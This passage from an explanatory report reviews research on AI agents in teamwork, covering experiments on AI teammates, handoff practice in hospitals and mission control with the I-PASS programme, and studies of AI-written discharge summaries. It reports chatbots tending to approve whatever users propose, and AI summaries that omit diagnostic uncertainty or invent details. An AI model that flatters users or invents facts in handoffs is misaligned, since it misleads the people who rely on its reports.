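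The experiment had only 17 teams, so its estimate of the crossover is imprecise. The estimate is 1.3 standard deviations, but the true size could plausibly be anything from 0.25 to 2.35. Every team had an agent, so the experiment can't show whether either version was better than having no agent. Nixon and colleagues also loosened both agents' rules after the first session. They argue that this can't explain the crossover because both versions changed at the same time, but the supportive agent arguably had tighter rules to begin with and may have gained more from the change.

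### Expert knowledge at Procter & Gamble

The best-known experiment on AI and teamwork produced much more positive results. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) ran one-day online workshops in 2024 for staff at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The 791 participants worked on real problems from their own business units, either alone or in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs had a chatbot built on GPT-4. Expert evaluators then scored the proposals without knowing who had written them or how.

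| Who wrote the proposal | Quality compared with one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | – | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 standard deviations | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 standard deviations | 15.0% |

A gain of 0.37 standard deviations would lift an average proposal above about 64% of those that people wrote alone without AI. One person with the chatbot did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a second person hardly changed the average, but may have produced more outstanding proposals. The 15% share of outstanding proposals from pairs with the chatbot is clearly higher than the 5.8% from people working alone without AI, but the comparisons with the other two groups are less certain.

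The chatbot also changed what people proposed. Among people working alone without it, research specialists tended towards technical ideas and commercial specialists towards marketing ones, but this difference disappeared among those who used it. Pairs without AI tended to produce either a technical proposal or a commercial one, probably because one partner's view won out, while pairs with AI more often produced something in between. The experiment comes closest here to showing an effect on how colleagues treat each other, and the result suggests that a chatbot can stop one specialist from dominating the other. However, the shift was moderate, and the researchers inferred it from the finished proposals.

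Participants with AI also reported a bigger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement during the task. The increase was 0.46 standard deviations for individuals and 0.64 for pairs, compared with 0.27 for pairs without AI. These questions were about people's own mood, which can improve without them feeling any closer to their colleagues, so the results aren't comparable with the Irvine students' answers about belonging.

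Everyone wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Human pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% of the time for participants with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that chatbots tend to approve of whatever their users propose, while a colleague is more likely to object. Participants with AI still ended up with better proposals because their ideas were better to start with.

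Participants used the chatbot as a tool, although the paper's title calls it a teammate. It answered when they asked it something. It didn't message anyone else, take on a job or change a file somebody was working on, so nobody had to keep track of what it was doing or hand anything over to it. It provided the knowledge a specialist from another department would have brought to the meeting. That is valuable, especially because managers at the company had said it was hard to get both departments into the same meeting.

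A colleague contributes more than knowledge to a project. A research specialist may know which laboratory is free in March, can promise to run a test there, and will probably speak up two weeks later if the commercial side changes the product. Someone who writes a proposal alone with a chatbot still needs all this to make the product. The experiment ended with the written proposal, so it provides little evidence on whether AI reduces the coordination that comes after.

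Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that about 60% of AI's benefit to individuals came from replacing what a human partner would have done. They reason that AI improved individuals' work by 0.37 standard deviations but pairs' work by only 0.15, and that the difference must be help that a partner already provides. They call the estimate indicative, but it deserves even less weight than that suggests, because the 0.15 isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Most participants were also strangers, and four of the paper's coauthors work for Procter & Gamble, which has given money to the Harvard institute behind the research.

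### Giving instructions to a partner

An agent that edits shared work is closer to what teams are now adopting. For *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) recruited 2,234 Americans to write online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each person had 40 minutes in a shared workspace with either another participant or an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent could send messages, rewrite text, and choose or generate pictures. Every ten seconds, the software prompted it to act or wait. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had until the end, but 94.5% of those with an agent guessed correctly.

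According to the October 2026 version of the paper, people with an agent:

- sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner;
- made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves;
- left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with 50% in human pairs (where the average has to be 50%);
- devoted a larger share of their messages to the task, and a smaller share to being friendly or expressing feelings.

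People still had to coordinate when they worked with the agent. They did less of the writing and spent more effort telling it what to write. They gradually learned what it could do. The agent's share of the writing rose in the minutes after someone praised its work, but praise between people had no such effect.

In one human pair, someone apologised for going to get coffee and their partner told them to take their time. People seldom show an agent this kind of courtesy, and apparently they lose nothing by leaving it out. Among people working with an agent, those who kept to the task produced better advertisements, and those who were more sociable produced worse ones. In human pairs, the more sociable people produced more advertisements. Ju and Aral didn't control how anyone talked, so they can't say that the friendliness caused the extra output. Pairs who got on well may have both chatted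 more and worked faster. Still, these results don't support the view that small talk between colleagues is wasted time.

Nobody in the experiment switched from an agent to a human partner. A useful follow-up would test whether people who give an agent clipped instructions all morning talk to colleagues the same way in the afternoon.

In the paper's main result, people working with an agent produced 50% more advertisements per worker than people working in human pairs. The published totals imply about 5.8 advertisements for each person with an agent and 3.8 for each person in a human pair. Two people working together therefore made about 7.7, more than a person and an agent did. Output per worker matters to an employer who pays by the hour, but the agent added less to the total than a second person would have. The experiment had no one working alone, so it can't show whether the agent added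 anything.

Raters scored the agent teams' text about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale, and their pictures slightly lower. The agent teams' advertisements were also more similar to one another. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times, advertisements from the two kinds of team performed equally well.

### The same agent at human speed

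People who work together also have to fit their timing to each other's. *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) studied this with Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make onion soup against the clock. Between them, they have to put onions in the pot, plate the soup and deliver it. The AI cook had learned the game by playing with copies of itself, and it wasn't a language model.

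In one study, 91 people played with the AI at its natural speed of one action per frame of the game. In the other, 85 people played with the AI after the researchers had slowed it to the pace of human players without changing how it chose actions.

When the AI played at full speed, people did more than it did at every stage of making the soup, even though it was faster. It had only played with cooks as fast as itself, so it had no experience with partners who paused so long between moves. When it played at human speed, the roles became clearer, with the AI doing more of its work on the onions and people concentrating on plating and delivery. A measure of how well the partners' contributions complemented each other rose by 0.73 standard deviations, a fairly large effect.

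The effect of slowing the AI on the number of soups delivered is harder to judge. Roessling and colleagues divided the mixed teams' score by that of the best all-human or all-AI team. The result was 0.13 with the AI at full speed and 0.75 at human speed, but slowing the AI also slowed the all-AI teams, so the mixed teams had a much lower score to match. They conclude that slowing the AI improved the division of labour but not the team's overall performance. Even at human speed, a person and an AI delivered fewer soups than two people did.

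The game is very different from office work, where slowness has no value in itself, but in both settings people need time to see what a partner is doing before they can find something useful to do alongside it. If an agent on Maya's team rewrites twenty files in four minutes, Tom can't test the first file while the agent works on the second, as he might if Maya were rewriting them. He can only wait and then check all twenty.

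An agent can also respond too slowly. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), which reports an experiment on waiting for a chatbot, suggests that people can cope with a delay when they have other work to do, but that even a short delay may disrupt turn-taking in a live discussion. This is an expectation that the researchers did not test in teams. It seems reasonable, and it implies that no single speed suits an agent that both joins meetings and works in the background.

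### Why the results differ

A comparison of the set-ups explains quite a lot.

| Experiment | People working with each AI | Time together | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* | Two | About 18 minutes | Talked as a fellow student |
| Nixon and colleagues | About three | About ten minutes a week | Talked in a fixed role, with a limit on its turns |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | One or two | One day | Answered questions |
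| Ju and Aral | One | 40 minutes | Talked and edited shared work |
| Roessling and colleagues | One | 20 rounds of a game | Did the same physical jobs as the player |

Two of the five studies paired one person with one AI. With no other people involved, they can show how people divide work with an agent, but not how an agent affects the way people treat each other. So the results for Ju and Aral's productive advertisers are consistent with those for the Irvine students who stopped responding to one another, and an agent could easily have both effects on the same team.

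The tasks also called for different things. A product proposal or an advertisement benefits from extra knowledge and fluent text, which language models readily supply, and outsiders can score the result. A group deciding whether to risk rescuers' lives for a reckless climber has no answer to look up. Its members have to listen to each other to reach a decision they can defend, and an AI that fills the chat leaves them less attention for doing so.

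An AI teammate's role affects the group even when the task and the time stay the same. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into groups of three for ten-minute typed discussions. Some groups had one or two AI members, and nobody knew that a member could be an AI. An AI told to disagree made the discussion worse and lowered people's psychological safety, their sense that they could speak up without being punished. An encouraging AI improved the discussion and left psychological safety unchanged. The effects didn't depend on how well people could tell which members were AI.

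This seems to conflict with *Out of sync*, where teams with the challenging agent started out ahead. But that agent asked questions about ideas the group had overlooked, which is gentler than disagreeing on principle, and the supportive agent in that study wasn't allowed to give opinions on the problem. The labels "supportive" and "challenging" are too vague for a team to know what to expect. It helps more to know whether the agent can contribute ideas, how often it speaks, and what prompts it to speak.

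How long teams worked with an agent has so far made the biggest difference to the conclusions. Only *Out of sync* followed the same teams for weeks, and its ranking of the two agents on collaboration reversed. This doesn't show that the negative effects in the climber experiment would also have faded, because the students in the course had a quieter agent and nobody measured whether it made them respond to each other less.

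None of the five experiments used an established team. The course came closest because its teams kept the same members, but researchers had formed them at random. Strangers have only the conversation to judge whether they are welcome, so an AI that talks too much may hurt them more than it would hurt colleagues who have worked together for years. But an established team, unlike strangers in an experiment, has habits that an agent can disrupt and private channels to retreat to, as some of Team Agent's teams did.

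Researchers could test this by giving an agent to a random half of a company's existing teams for several months and measuring how teammates in both halves respond to each other. They could then take the agent away to see whether a team that has learned to bring in its quieter members still does so without reminders, a question that Nixon and colleagues raise.

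## What gets lost when work passes between people and agents?

In most of the experiments above, people and an AI worked at the same time. Teams also pass work between people and agents over hours or days. Maya may write a specification for an agent to follow overnight, or Tom may read on Monday what an agent did with some data on Friday. Each is a handoff, and whoever takes over has only what the other passed on, plus the answers to any questions they think to ask.

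Researchers have studied handoffs most closely in hospitals and control rooms, where a missing detail can kill or maim someone. In 1995, surgeons in Tampa, Florida, amputated the wrong leg of a patient. A clerk had entered the wrong leg, and the error didn't come up when one nurse handed off to the next.

### Shift changes in mission control

Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, cited the Tampa case and looked outside medicine for better practice. They listed 21 strategies that might make a handoff safer, then searched for them in notes from 422 hours of observation at NASA's space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. Staff used 19 of the 21 in at least one of these places.

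In all four settings, the person arriving talked face to face with the person leaving, usually for 15 minutes at most, and asked questions. In 16 handoffs at mission control, eight of the 75 questions were attempts to catch a mistake, such as "Do you know that for sure?" Someone who has just arrived can sometimes see an error that a colleague has stopped noticing after eight hours.

Several other strategies would be easy to leave out of a written note:

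- The person arriving looks at the system for themselves. Nuclear operators "walk the board", checking the panels and alarms, and most staff read the recent log entries before the conversation.
- Both people put off other actions until they have finished talking.
- The person leaving explains the team's position on possible changes of plan. One shuttle controller passed on the view that a leaking power unit should stay off during re-entry, so the next controller could defend it if somebody reopened the question.
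- Everyone can tell when responsibility passes. One ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in your headphones before the other person had handed over, because doing so means you are taking charge.
- At mission control, the two shifts overlap for an hour, so the person leaving can correct misunderstandings as they appear.

Patterson and colleagues never saw anyone repeat information back to check it, or cover the topics in the same order every time. Hospitals later adopted both practices. The observers had collected their notes for other purposes and may have missed things. Nobody tested which strategies prevented errors.

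Patterson and colleagues also described hospital wards where nurses recorded a spoken summary on tape before going home. The whole next shift heard about every patient, which was useful in an emergency, but no one could ask the tape a question. The researchers suggested keeping the tape and adding a short meeting in which one nurse hands the other a phone, pager or card that stands for the patient. An agent's written note can't answer questions either, and usually no object is handed over with it to mark the change in responsibility. Uncertainty about who is responsible, and from when, has been a major contributor to medical error, according to AHRQ's *Tool: Handoff*, a guide from the US government's healthcare research agency.

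### I-PASS in nine hospitals

The best evidence that a better handoff prevents harm comes from a programme called I-PASS, named after the five things a handoff should include:

- **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is.
- **Patient summary:** what has happened so far, and the current plan.
- **Action list:** what somebody still has to do.
- **Situation awareness and contingency plans:** what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
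- **Synthesis by receiver:** the doctor taking over repeats back the main points and asks questions.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), by Amy Starmer and colleagues, compares errors before and after doctors in training started using I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, then counted again for six months at the same time of year. Research nurses searched the records of 10,740 admissions for possible errors. Two doctors then judged each possible error without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

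| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm from preventable errors, per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented, per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes of conversation per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

After the hospitals introduced I-PASS, errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, and handoff conversations took no longer. The study had no comparison hospitals without I-PASS, so something else could have caused the improvement. But the hospitals started at three different times, and the rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed, as you would expect if the programme was responsible. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant change in errors, even though their handoffs improved, and two of those three recorded slightly more errors than before. Diagnostic errors fell by about a third, but medication errors,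 the most common kind, didn't fall significantly.

Doctors in the I-PASS program had a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and senior staff watched them hand over and gave feedback. A team that only pastes the five I-PASS headings into an agent's instructions shouldn't expect the same 23% reduction. Even with training, benefits to patients can be hard to detect. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that orthopaedic handoffs were still better 18 months later, but hospital readmissions hadn't changed significantly.

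Because the hospitals introduced all the changes at once, Starmer and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from having receivers repeat information back. Doctors did this significantly more often at all nine hospitals. The argument for it is that a sender can't know what the receiver has misunderstood until the receiver says something. It is also the only one of the five elements that the sender can't complete alone. An agent can fill in the first four within seconds, but the fifth requires the receiver to read the note properly and respond.

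### Handoff notes that language models write

Hospitals have also tested whether language models can write the notes. Most of the studies are about discharge summaries, which describe a patient's hospital stay for their next doctor.

In a ten-week pilot that Stanford University (2026) describes, 11 hospital doctors could use or ignore AI-written summaries. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), the doctors used some of the AI's text in 57% of 384 discharges. Of the 100 summaries they gave detailed feedback on, a quarter left something out and a fifth contained an inaccuracy, but only 2% included anything invented. The doctors thought 88 of the 100 could have done no harm even unedited.

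TechTarget quotes the study's three categories of omission from the summaries: plans for stable long-term conditions, details that deserved more emphasis, and "incomplete conveyance of diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses". For example, a patient's doctors might think the trouble is probably pneumonia but not have ruled out a blood clot, while the summary lists only pneumonia. That summary may be defensible as written, but the next doctor doesn't learn of the doubt, which would be a reason to look again if the antibiotics don't work. In the study, doctors could identify the omissions when they reviewed the drafts, which is reassuring, but those doctors were discharging the patient and knew the case. The person receiving a summary usually has no way to notice what is missing.

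*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a stricter comparison, run at a Dutch hospital in April 2025. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries, one written by a doctor and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. The AI's summaries were about as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. They rejected nine of the AI's summaries, about 3%.

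Older systems made up more information. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, tested GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits and found that only a third of its summaries had no errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts in which made-up information was rare.

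| Study | Left something out | Got something wrong | Invented something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University, 100 summaries | 25% | 20% | 2% |
| *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, 50 drafts | 6 cases | – | 1 case |
| Williams and colleagues, 100 summaries by GPT-4 | 47% | 10% | 42% |

The studies define errors differently, so the columns give only a rough comparison. Omissions are the most common problem in all three. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which analysed 147 comments from 10 doctors, also concluded that omissions may be a bigger threat than invented material. One exception is *Evaluating hospital course summarization*, a study at New York University's hospital, where the AI's accounts were at least as complete as the doctors' but contained more invented material.

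Some of the omissions don't matter. In the audit of 50 drafts, six doctors had also written up the same cases by hand, and 58% of their notes left out the same items the AI had missed. The AI invented only one detail, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted it while editing, and the least experienced one left it in.

Ratings of harm are mostly low, but a few are serious. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for poisoned patients from DeepSeek, ChatGPT and doctors, with 256 records from each. Reviewers judged that eight of DeepSeek's records, five of ChatGPT's and two of the doctors' could do serious harm. The study suggests that some of these errors came from firm recommendations that didn't acknowledge that the diagnosis was uncertain.

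*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an older study, but it is the closest match to a handoff in the I-PASS sense. Three senior emergency doctors rated notes for 50 patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. On a five-point safety scale, the AI's notes averaged 4.06 and the doctors' 4.50. None of the AI's errors looked life-threatening. The more serious concerns came from gaps and faulty reasoning. In five ratings, the raters found invented information, and each time they judged the risk to be mild. The system used Llama 2, a small model by today's standards, so the scores are out of date. But anyone who evaluates notes automatically should still worry that software comparing the text of the notes with reference documents scored the AI's well above the doctors', the opposite of what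 the three raters concluded.

All of these are judgements about a document. The I-PASS study counted errors that reached real wards, which most research on AI-written handoffs has not yet done. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that AI drafts saved nurses time at three hospitals in Taiwan, but leaves comparing the drafts with the nurses' final versions to future work. A randomised trial at the University of Pennsylvania measures the minutes doctors spend drafting as its main outcome and lists the incoming doctors' opinion of the handoff much further down, according to a registry entry reproduced in Syfrah (2025).

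A model might also help by listening to a handoff and pointing out gaps. Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026) tested this on 203 invented conversations between nurses in *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*. On a scale where 1 means finding everything with no false alarms, GPT-5.2 scored 0.85 at recognising whether the nurses had covered items such as allergies and the discharge plan. It scored only 0.41 at picking out vague or uncertain statements, such as "Bloods to be checked later", which doesn't say who will check them. The two nurses who prepared the correct answers barely agreed on what counted as uncertain, so the low score partly reflects a task with no clear answer. The model did much better when a speaker admitted to not knowing something, scoring 0.84, though there were few examples. People who want an agent to pass on their doubts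 would therefore do better to state them outright.

### The "what" without the "why"

Unlike a patient's notes, which describe one person over a few days, a project's records can pile up for months while the project changes. Lindley and colleagues call this a problem of "coordination continuity", meaning how well people and agents keep a workable basis for fitting their actions together as the work goes on. They developed the idea from three teams.

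The first was the scientific team with the shared repository, whose members had different expertise and were rarely in the same place. Before an analysis, the team's agent asked rounds of questions, which Lindley and colleagues call "question loops". The answers went into a specification, which also recorded the study's terms, its limits and the decisions already made. The agent then used the specification to write code and run the analysis.

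In the loop where three people gave three different answers, each could otherwise have given the agent a clear instruction, and two would have been surprised by the result. A question loop is similar to synthesis by receiver because the agent taking over the work makes the people handing it over say what they mean before it starts.

But the loops didn't preserve everything that happened around the screen. People argued, reframed the question and made side decisions, and only some of this reached the prompt or the specification. The software was designed for a single user, so comments from anyone who wasn't typing were often lost. When a member later passed the agent's code or analysis to a colleague, the colleague could see what the agent had done but not necessarily why. A statistician checking a biologist's analysis needs the reasons more than the steps, since a choice that looks wrong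 may have been made for a good reason. People filled in the reasons from memory, with mixed success.

The second team did machine-learning research and relied on meetings. It set objectives every quarter, planned work in two-week blocks and reviewed each block at the end. Between meetings, members could believe they shared an objective while holding slightly different ideas of what counted as success. Because nobody disagreed out loud, they didn't notice these differences until the next review. The slides recorded what the team had decided but rarely which alternatives it had rejected. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis, which widened the gap between what the team had made and what any one member understood.

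The third team was the researchers themselves. They tried to put as much of their work as possible into one repository, including goals, specifications and transcripts of all their meetings (186 by the time of writing). They also marked text that agents had added, so that it wouldn't go unreviewed. The agents still consulted outdated goals first, although the newer thinking was often in the transcripts. Adding more material to the repository wouldn't have solved this, because the agents already had the right information but couldn't tell that it should override the outdated goals.

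### When a record stops being true

Lindley and colleagues propose that people and agents should be able to see a record's status as well as its contents. They give four examples of what they call coordination properties. The refund team's checklist, with its noon release, illustrates each one.

| Property | What it means for the checklist |
|---|---|
| Current or historical | Is this the plan for today's release, or for one that has already happened? |
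| Upheld or superseded | Does noon still hold, or has the team moved the release since? |
| Accepted or opposed | Has everyone agreed to noon, or did one person just type it in? |
| Fit for role | Is the agent that posts announcements still set up for this release? |

These labels can change. The checklist was current at nine on Thursday morning and superseded soon after eleven, though its text hadn't changed. Its status also depended on who was reading. Maya knew that noon was off, but as far as Luis could tell, he was still right to rely on it. Acceptance can be the hardest property to judge from a record. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (Çögenli, 2026) compared long projects that one researcher carried out with two chatbots, and found that continuing a conversation didn't mean the researcher had endorsed what the chatbot proposed. An agent that reads such a conversation later could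 easily mistake an unanswered suggestion for a decision.

The same paper by Lindley and colleagues describes a cycle in which a team builds enough shared understanding to act, and then acts. People's ideas of the work drift apart, and the team rebuilds enough agreement to take the next step. These stages can overlap. Some drift is useful because it comes from people learning things, and trying to prevent all of it would mean constant meetings.

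Lindley and colleagues would stop and rebuild at "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on a record whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people. For example, an agent is at such a moment when it is about to tell every customer about a new button, but not when it is correcting a spelling mistake in a draft, even if it is working from the same old checklist both times. Handoffs qualify almost by definition, and so does returning to a project after time away.

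Nobody has tested this framework. Lindley and colleagues built it from their three small cases, one of which was their own workplace, and they say the cases illustrate the ideas but don't confirm them. The definition also has a problem. It requires the agent to stop when a record's status is uncertain, but the noon checklist, with its four names and a time, didn't look uncertain. Nothing in it suggested that anyone had changed their mind on a call. An agent that waits until it has doubts will miss the most dangerous cases. It would probably be safer to make the agent check before any action that is hard to reverse, however sure it is, and accept a few unnecessary questions. Lindley and colleagues do include limited reversibility among the signals a system could use, along with a transfer of responsibility and a commitment to one interpretation.

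### Do context files help?

Many software teams try to prevent the problem with a context file, a document stored with the code that tells agents how the project works. It can save people from repeating themselves. But according to Lindley and colleagues, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found that context files made agents more expensive to run and didn't generally improve their success at tasks.

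One possible explanation is that a coding agent can learn much of what such a file contains by reading the code, so the file mostly gives it more to read. The scientific team had a better experience with its repository, which users said gave agents context from the start and let them make connections between studies. This doesn't contradict the finding about coding tasks, because the improvement wasn't measured and the repository held information that nobody could work out from code, such as data definitions and knowledge about devices.

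Task success may be the wrong measure for some of what teams put in context files. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, vague or missing rules hardly affected whether agents completed a task, but greatly reduced how often they followed the rules. A line such as "ask Luis before using the customer list" might therefore not raise an agent's success rate but still keep it from using the list without asking him. A sensible context file would be short and contain only dated decisions, reasons and rules that the code doesn't reveal. Somebody also has to delete lines that no longer apply, which teams rarely plan for.

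### A half-finished analysis

An invented handoff on Maya's team shows how the five I-PASS elements might work with an agent. Luis wants to know whether customers write to him less about refunds now that they can claim them in the app. On Friday Maya asks an agent to start the analysis, and on Monday Tom takes over. The agent has left this note:

> Messages about refunds fell from 30 to 18 per 100 refunds after the update. The script and chart are in the folder. The remaining work is to add last week's data and write the summary.

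The note is accurate, but it leaves out nearly everything Maya and the agent discussed. There have been 2,000 refunds since the update and 500 messages about them, or 25 messages per 100 refunds. On Friday Maya decided to exclude 140 messages from customers whose cards had been charged twice, because the payment processor had caused the double charges. That leaves 360 messages, or 18 per 100 refunds. The agent also had no record of phone calls, which Luis logs separately.

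The table rewrites the note with the I-PASS elements. The last row is Tom's reply.

| Element | The rewritten handoff | The error it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | "Provisional. Please don't quote the 18 outside the team yet." | Tom tells the company's managers on Monday that messages have fallen by 40%. |
| Summary | "The 18 leaves out 140 messages about double charges. Maya decided this on Friday because the payment processor caused them. With them, it is 25." | Tom finds that 140 messages are missing, takes it for a bug and puts them back. |
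| Action list | "Tom: add last week's data. Luis: send the phone log. Nobody has asked Luis for it yet." | Tom assumes that the agent has asked, and waits for a log that isn't coming. |
| Contingency | "If phone calls about refunds have gone up, stop and tell Maya." | The team celebrates a fall in messages when customers have simply started to ring instead. |
| Synthesis | "So I add last week, keep the double charges out, and hold the result until we have the phone log. Does the 30 leave out double charges too?" | The team compares two figures that it calculated in different ways. |

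Tom's question matters most, because the agent had applied Maya's decision only to the messages after the update. Before the update, 3 of the 30 messages per 100 refunds were about double charges, so the fair comparison is 27 with 18, a fall of a third instead of 40%. The agent couldn't have put this in its note because it hadn't noticed the problem. Finding it took someone new to the work who was trying to restate it in their own words.

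Nobody seems to have tested I-PASS on handoffs with agents, and using it would be harder than the example makes it look. An agent can fill in every heading with the wrong information. The hospital studies suggest that doubts are among the details most likely to be lost, so Maya, who was there on Friday, should check the lines on severity and contingencies before Tom relies on them. This takes her a minute or two and adds to the coordination work the agent has created.

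Tom also needs someone who can answer his questions. At mission control the outgoing controller stayed for an hour, but the agent's session may have ended on Friday. A new session can read the script and see that it treats the two periods differently, but it can't recover Maya's reason for excluding the double charges unless someone wrote it down. It may make up a plausible reason instead. Tom can ask the agent about the code, but he should ask Maya about her decision.

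When Tom hands work back to the agent, he can ask it to restate the job before it starts, including what would make it stop. The restatement is worth reading closely, because models are good at writing fluent summaries and, as the puzzle with GPT-4.1 showed, can lose a correction soon after accepting it. Asking "What will you do if the phone log shows more calls?" is a better check than asking "Is that clear?"

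The handoff also needs a visible sign of who has the task, like the dispatcher's headphones. Tom says in his reply in the table what he will do, but the task tracker may still show the analysis under Maya's name, with the agent listed as working on it. If Luis finds a mistake on Wednesday, he could reasonably go to Maya, Tom or the agent. Tom can make it clear who is responsible by putting his own name on the task when he replies.

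## Who catches an agent's mistakes?

Tom found the mismatch in the refund figures while restating somebody else's work, although nobody had asked him to look for errors. Human teams catch many mistakes this way. When an agent does more of the work, people have fewer chances to notice errors by chance, so somebody has to look for them on purpose.

### Cross-checking in human teams

In 2007, Emily Patterson and colleagues described how teams catch errors through "collaborative cross-checking", in which at least two people or groups with different perspectives check whether each other's assumptions or actions are sound. If it works, the team finds an error early enough to limit the damage. They based their account on three healthcare incidents, so it explains how cross-checks work and fail but not how often.

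A reviewer's different perspective matters as much as the second check. A pharmacist who reads a prescription hasn't examined the patient, but knows the usual dose and which drugs don't mix. A second doctor who shares the first one's assumption about the patient may see nothing wrong with the same prescription.

Suppose Maya's code refuses refunds above $300, although the team had agreed on a limit of $500. Priya tries the form while writing the help page, gets an error message and asks Maya about it. No plan lists Priya as a checker, and the team doesn't know that her work serves as a check. If an agent writes the help page from the code instead, Priya saves an hour, but the page will repeat the app's $300 limit and the team will lose that check.

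### Watching a machine that is usually right

The basic difficulty, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. She cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators who no longer do the job also lose the skill they need to judge it. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

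Later researchers called part of this problem complacency. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. People missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They did well when monitoring the system was their only task, which suggests that people with too much to do shift their attention away from whatever seems to be working. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

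A document is easier to check than a gauge, because it doesn't change while the reviewer reads it and the reviewer can go back to it. But reviewers have other work, and agents have given them more to review. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) cites evidence that people check less when they are short of time, overloaded or dealing with complex work, which is also when failures are most likely.

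The same paper models the choice mathematically. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result, and picks the best option after accounting for the effort each takes. In the model, some workers check less than would be best for their employer, even though they are neither careless nor biased.

In an invented example, checking one of an agent's letters takes five minutes, and one letter in 50 contains an error. Maya spots 90% of the errors in letters she checks, so catching each one takes her about 4 hours 40 minutes of checking. Tom spots half, so catching each one takes him 8 hours 20 minutes. If an error takes six hours to put right, checking is worthwhile for Maya but not for Tom. If a new model then halves the error rate, checking stops being worthwhile for Maya too. *Delegation and Verification under AI* shows that near such a threshold, a tiny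 difference in checking ability can produce completely different behaviour. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the customer, which may be much greater than the loss of six hours of the team's time.

### The experiment with ALEX-3

Companies have started to give agents names and job titles, which might change how carefully people check them. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with managers in human resources and finance. In a survey of 1,261 managers, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

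Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained deliberate errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budget documents. The documents were the same whatever the managers read about where the drafts had come from:

- **AI tool:** the manager had produced them with an AI tool that they had recently started using.
- **AI employee:** ALEX-3, an AI employee, had drafted them. It had joined the manager's team six months earlier and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
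- **Human employee:** Alex, a recent hire who had joined the team six months earlier, had drafted them.

Wiles and colleagues scored each review by combining the share of errors the manager found with the share of the manager's flags that were real errors. They also offered each manager another reviewer. Almost every manager accepted when this was free, so the researchers repeated the offer with tickets at stake. Managers who asked for help gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

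Across all the managers, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The average review score changed by less than half a point out of 100.

The effects appeared among managers whose organisations already listed agents on a chart. In the table, the figure for the tool version is the average, and the figure for the employee version is that average plus the estimated effect of the new label.

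| | All managers, AI tool | All managers, AI employee | Agents on the chart, AI tool | Agents on the chart, AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review score (out of 100) | 48 | 48 | 44 | 37 |
| Share of errors found | 41% | 41% | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer, with a stake | 46% | 48% | 50% | 72% |
| Accountability given to themselves | 59 | 58 | 51 | 42 |
| Accountability given to the AI | 14 | 17 | 19 | 27 |

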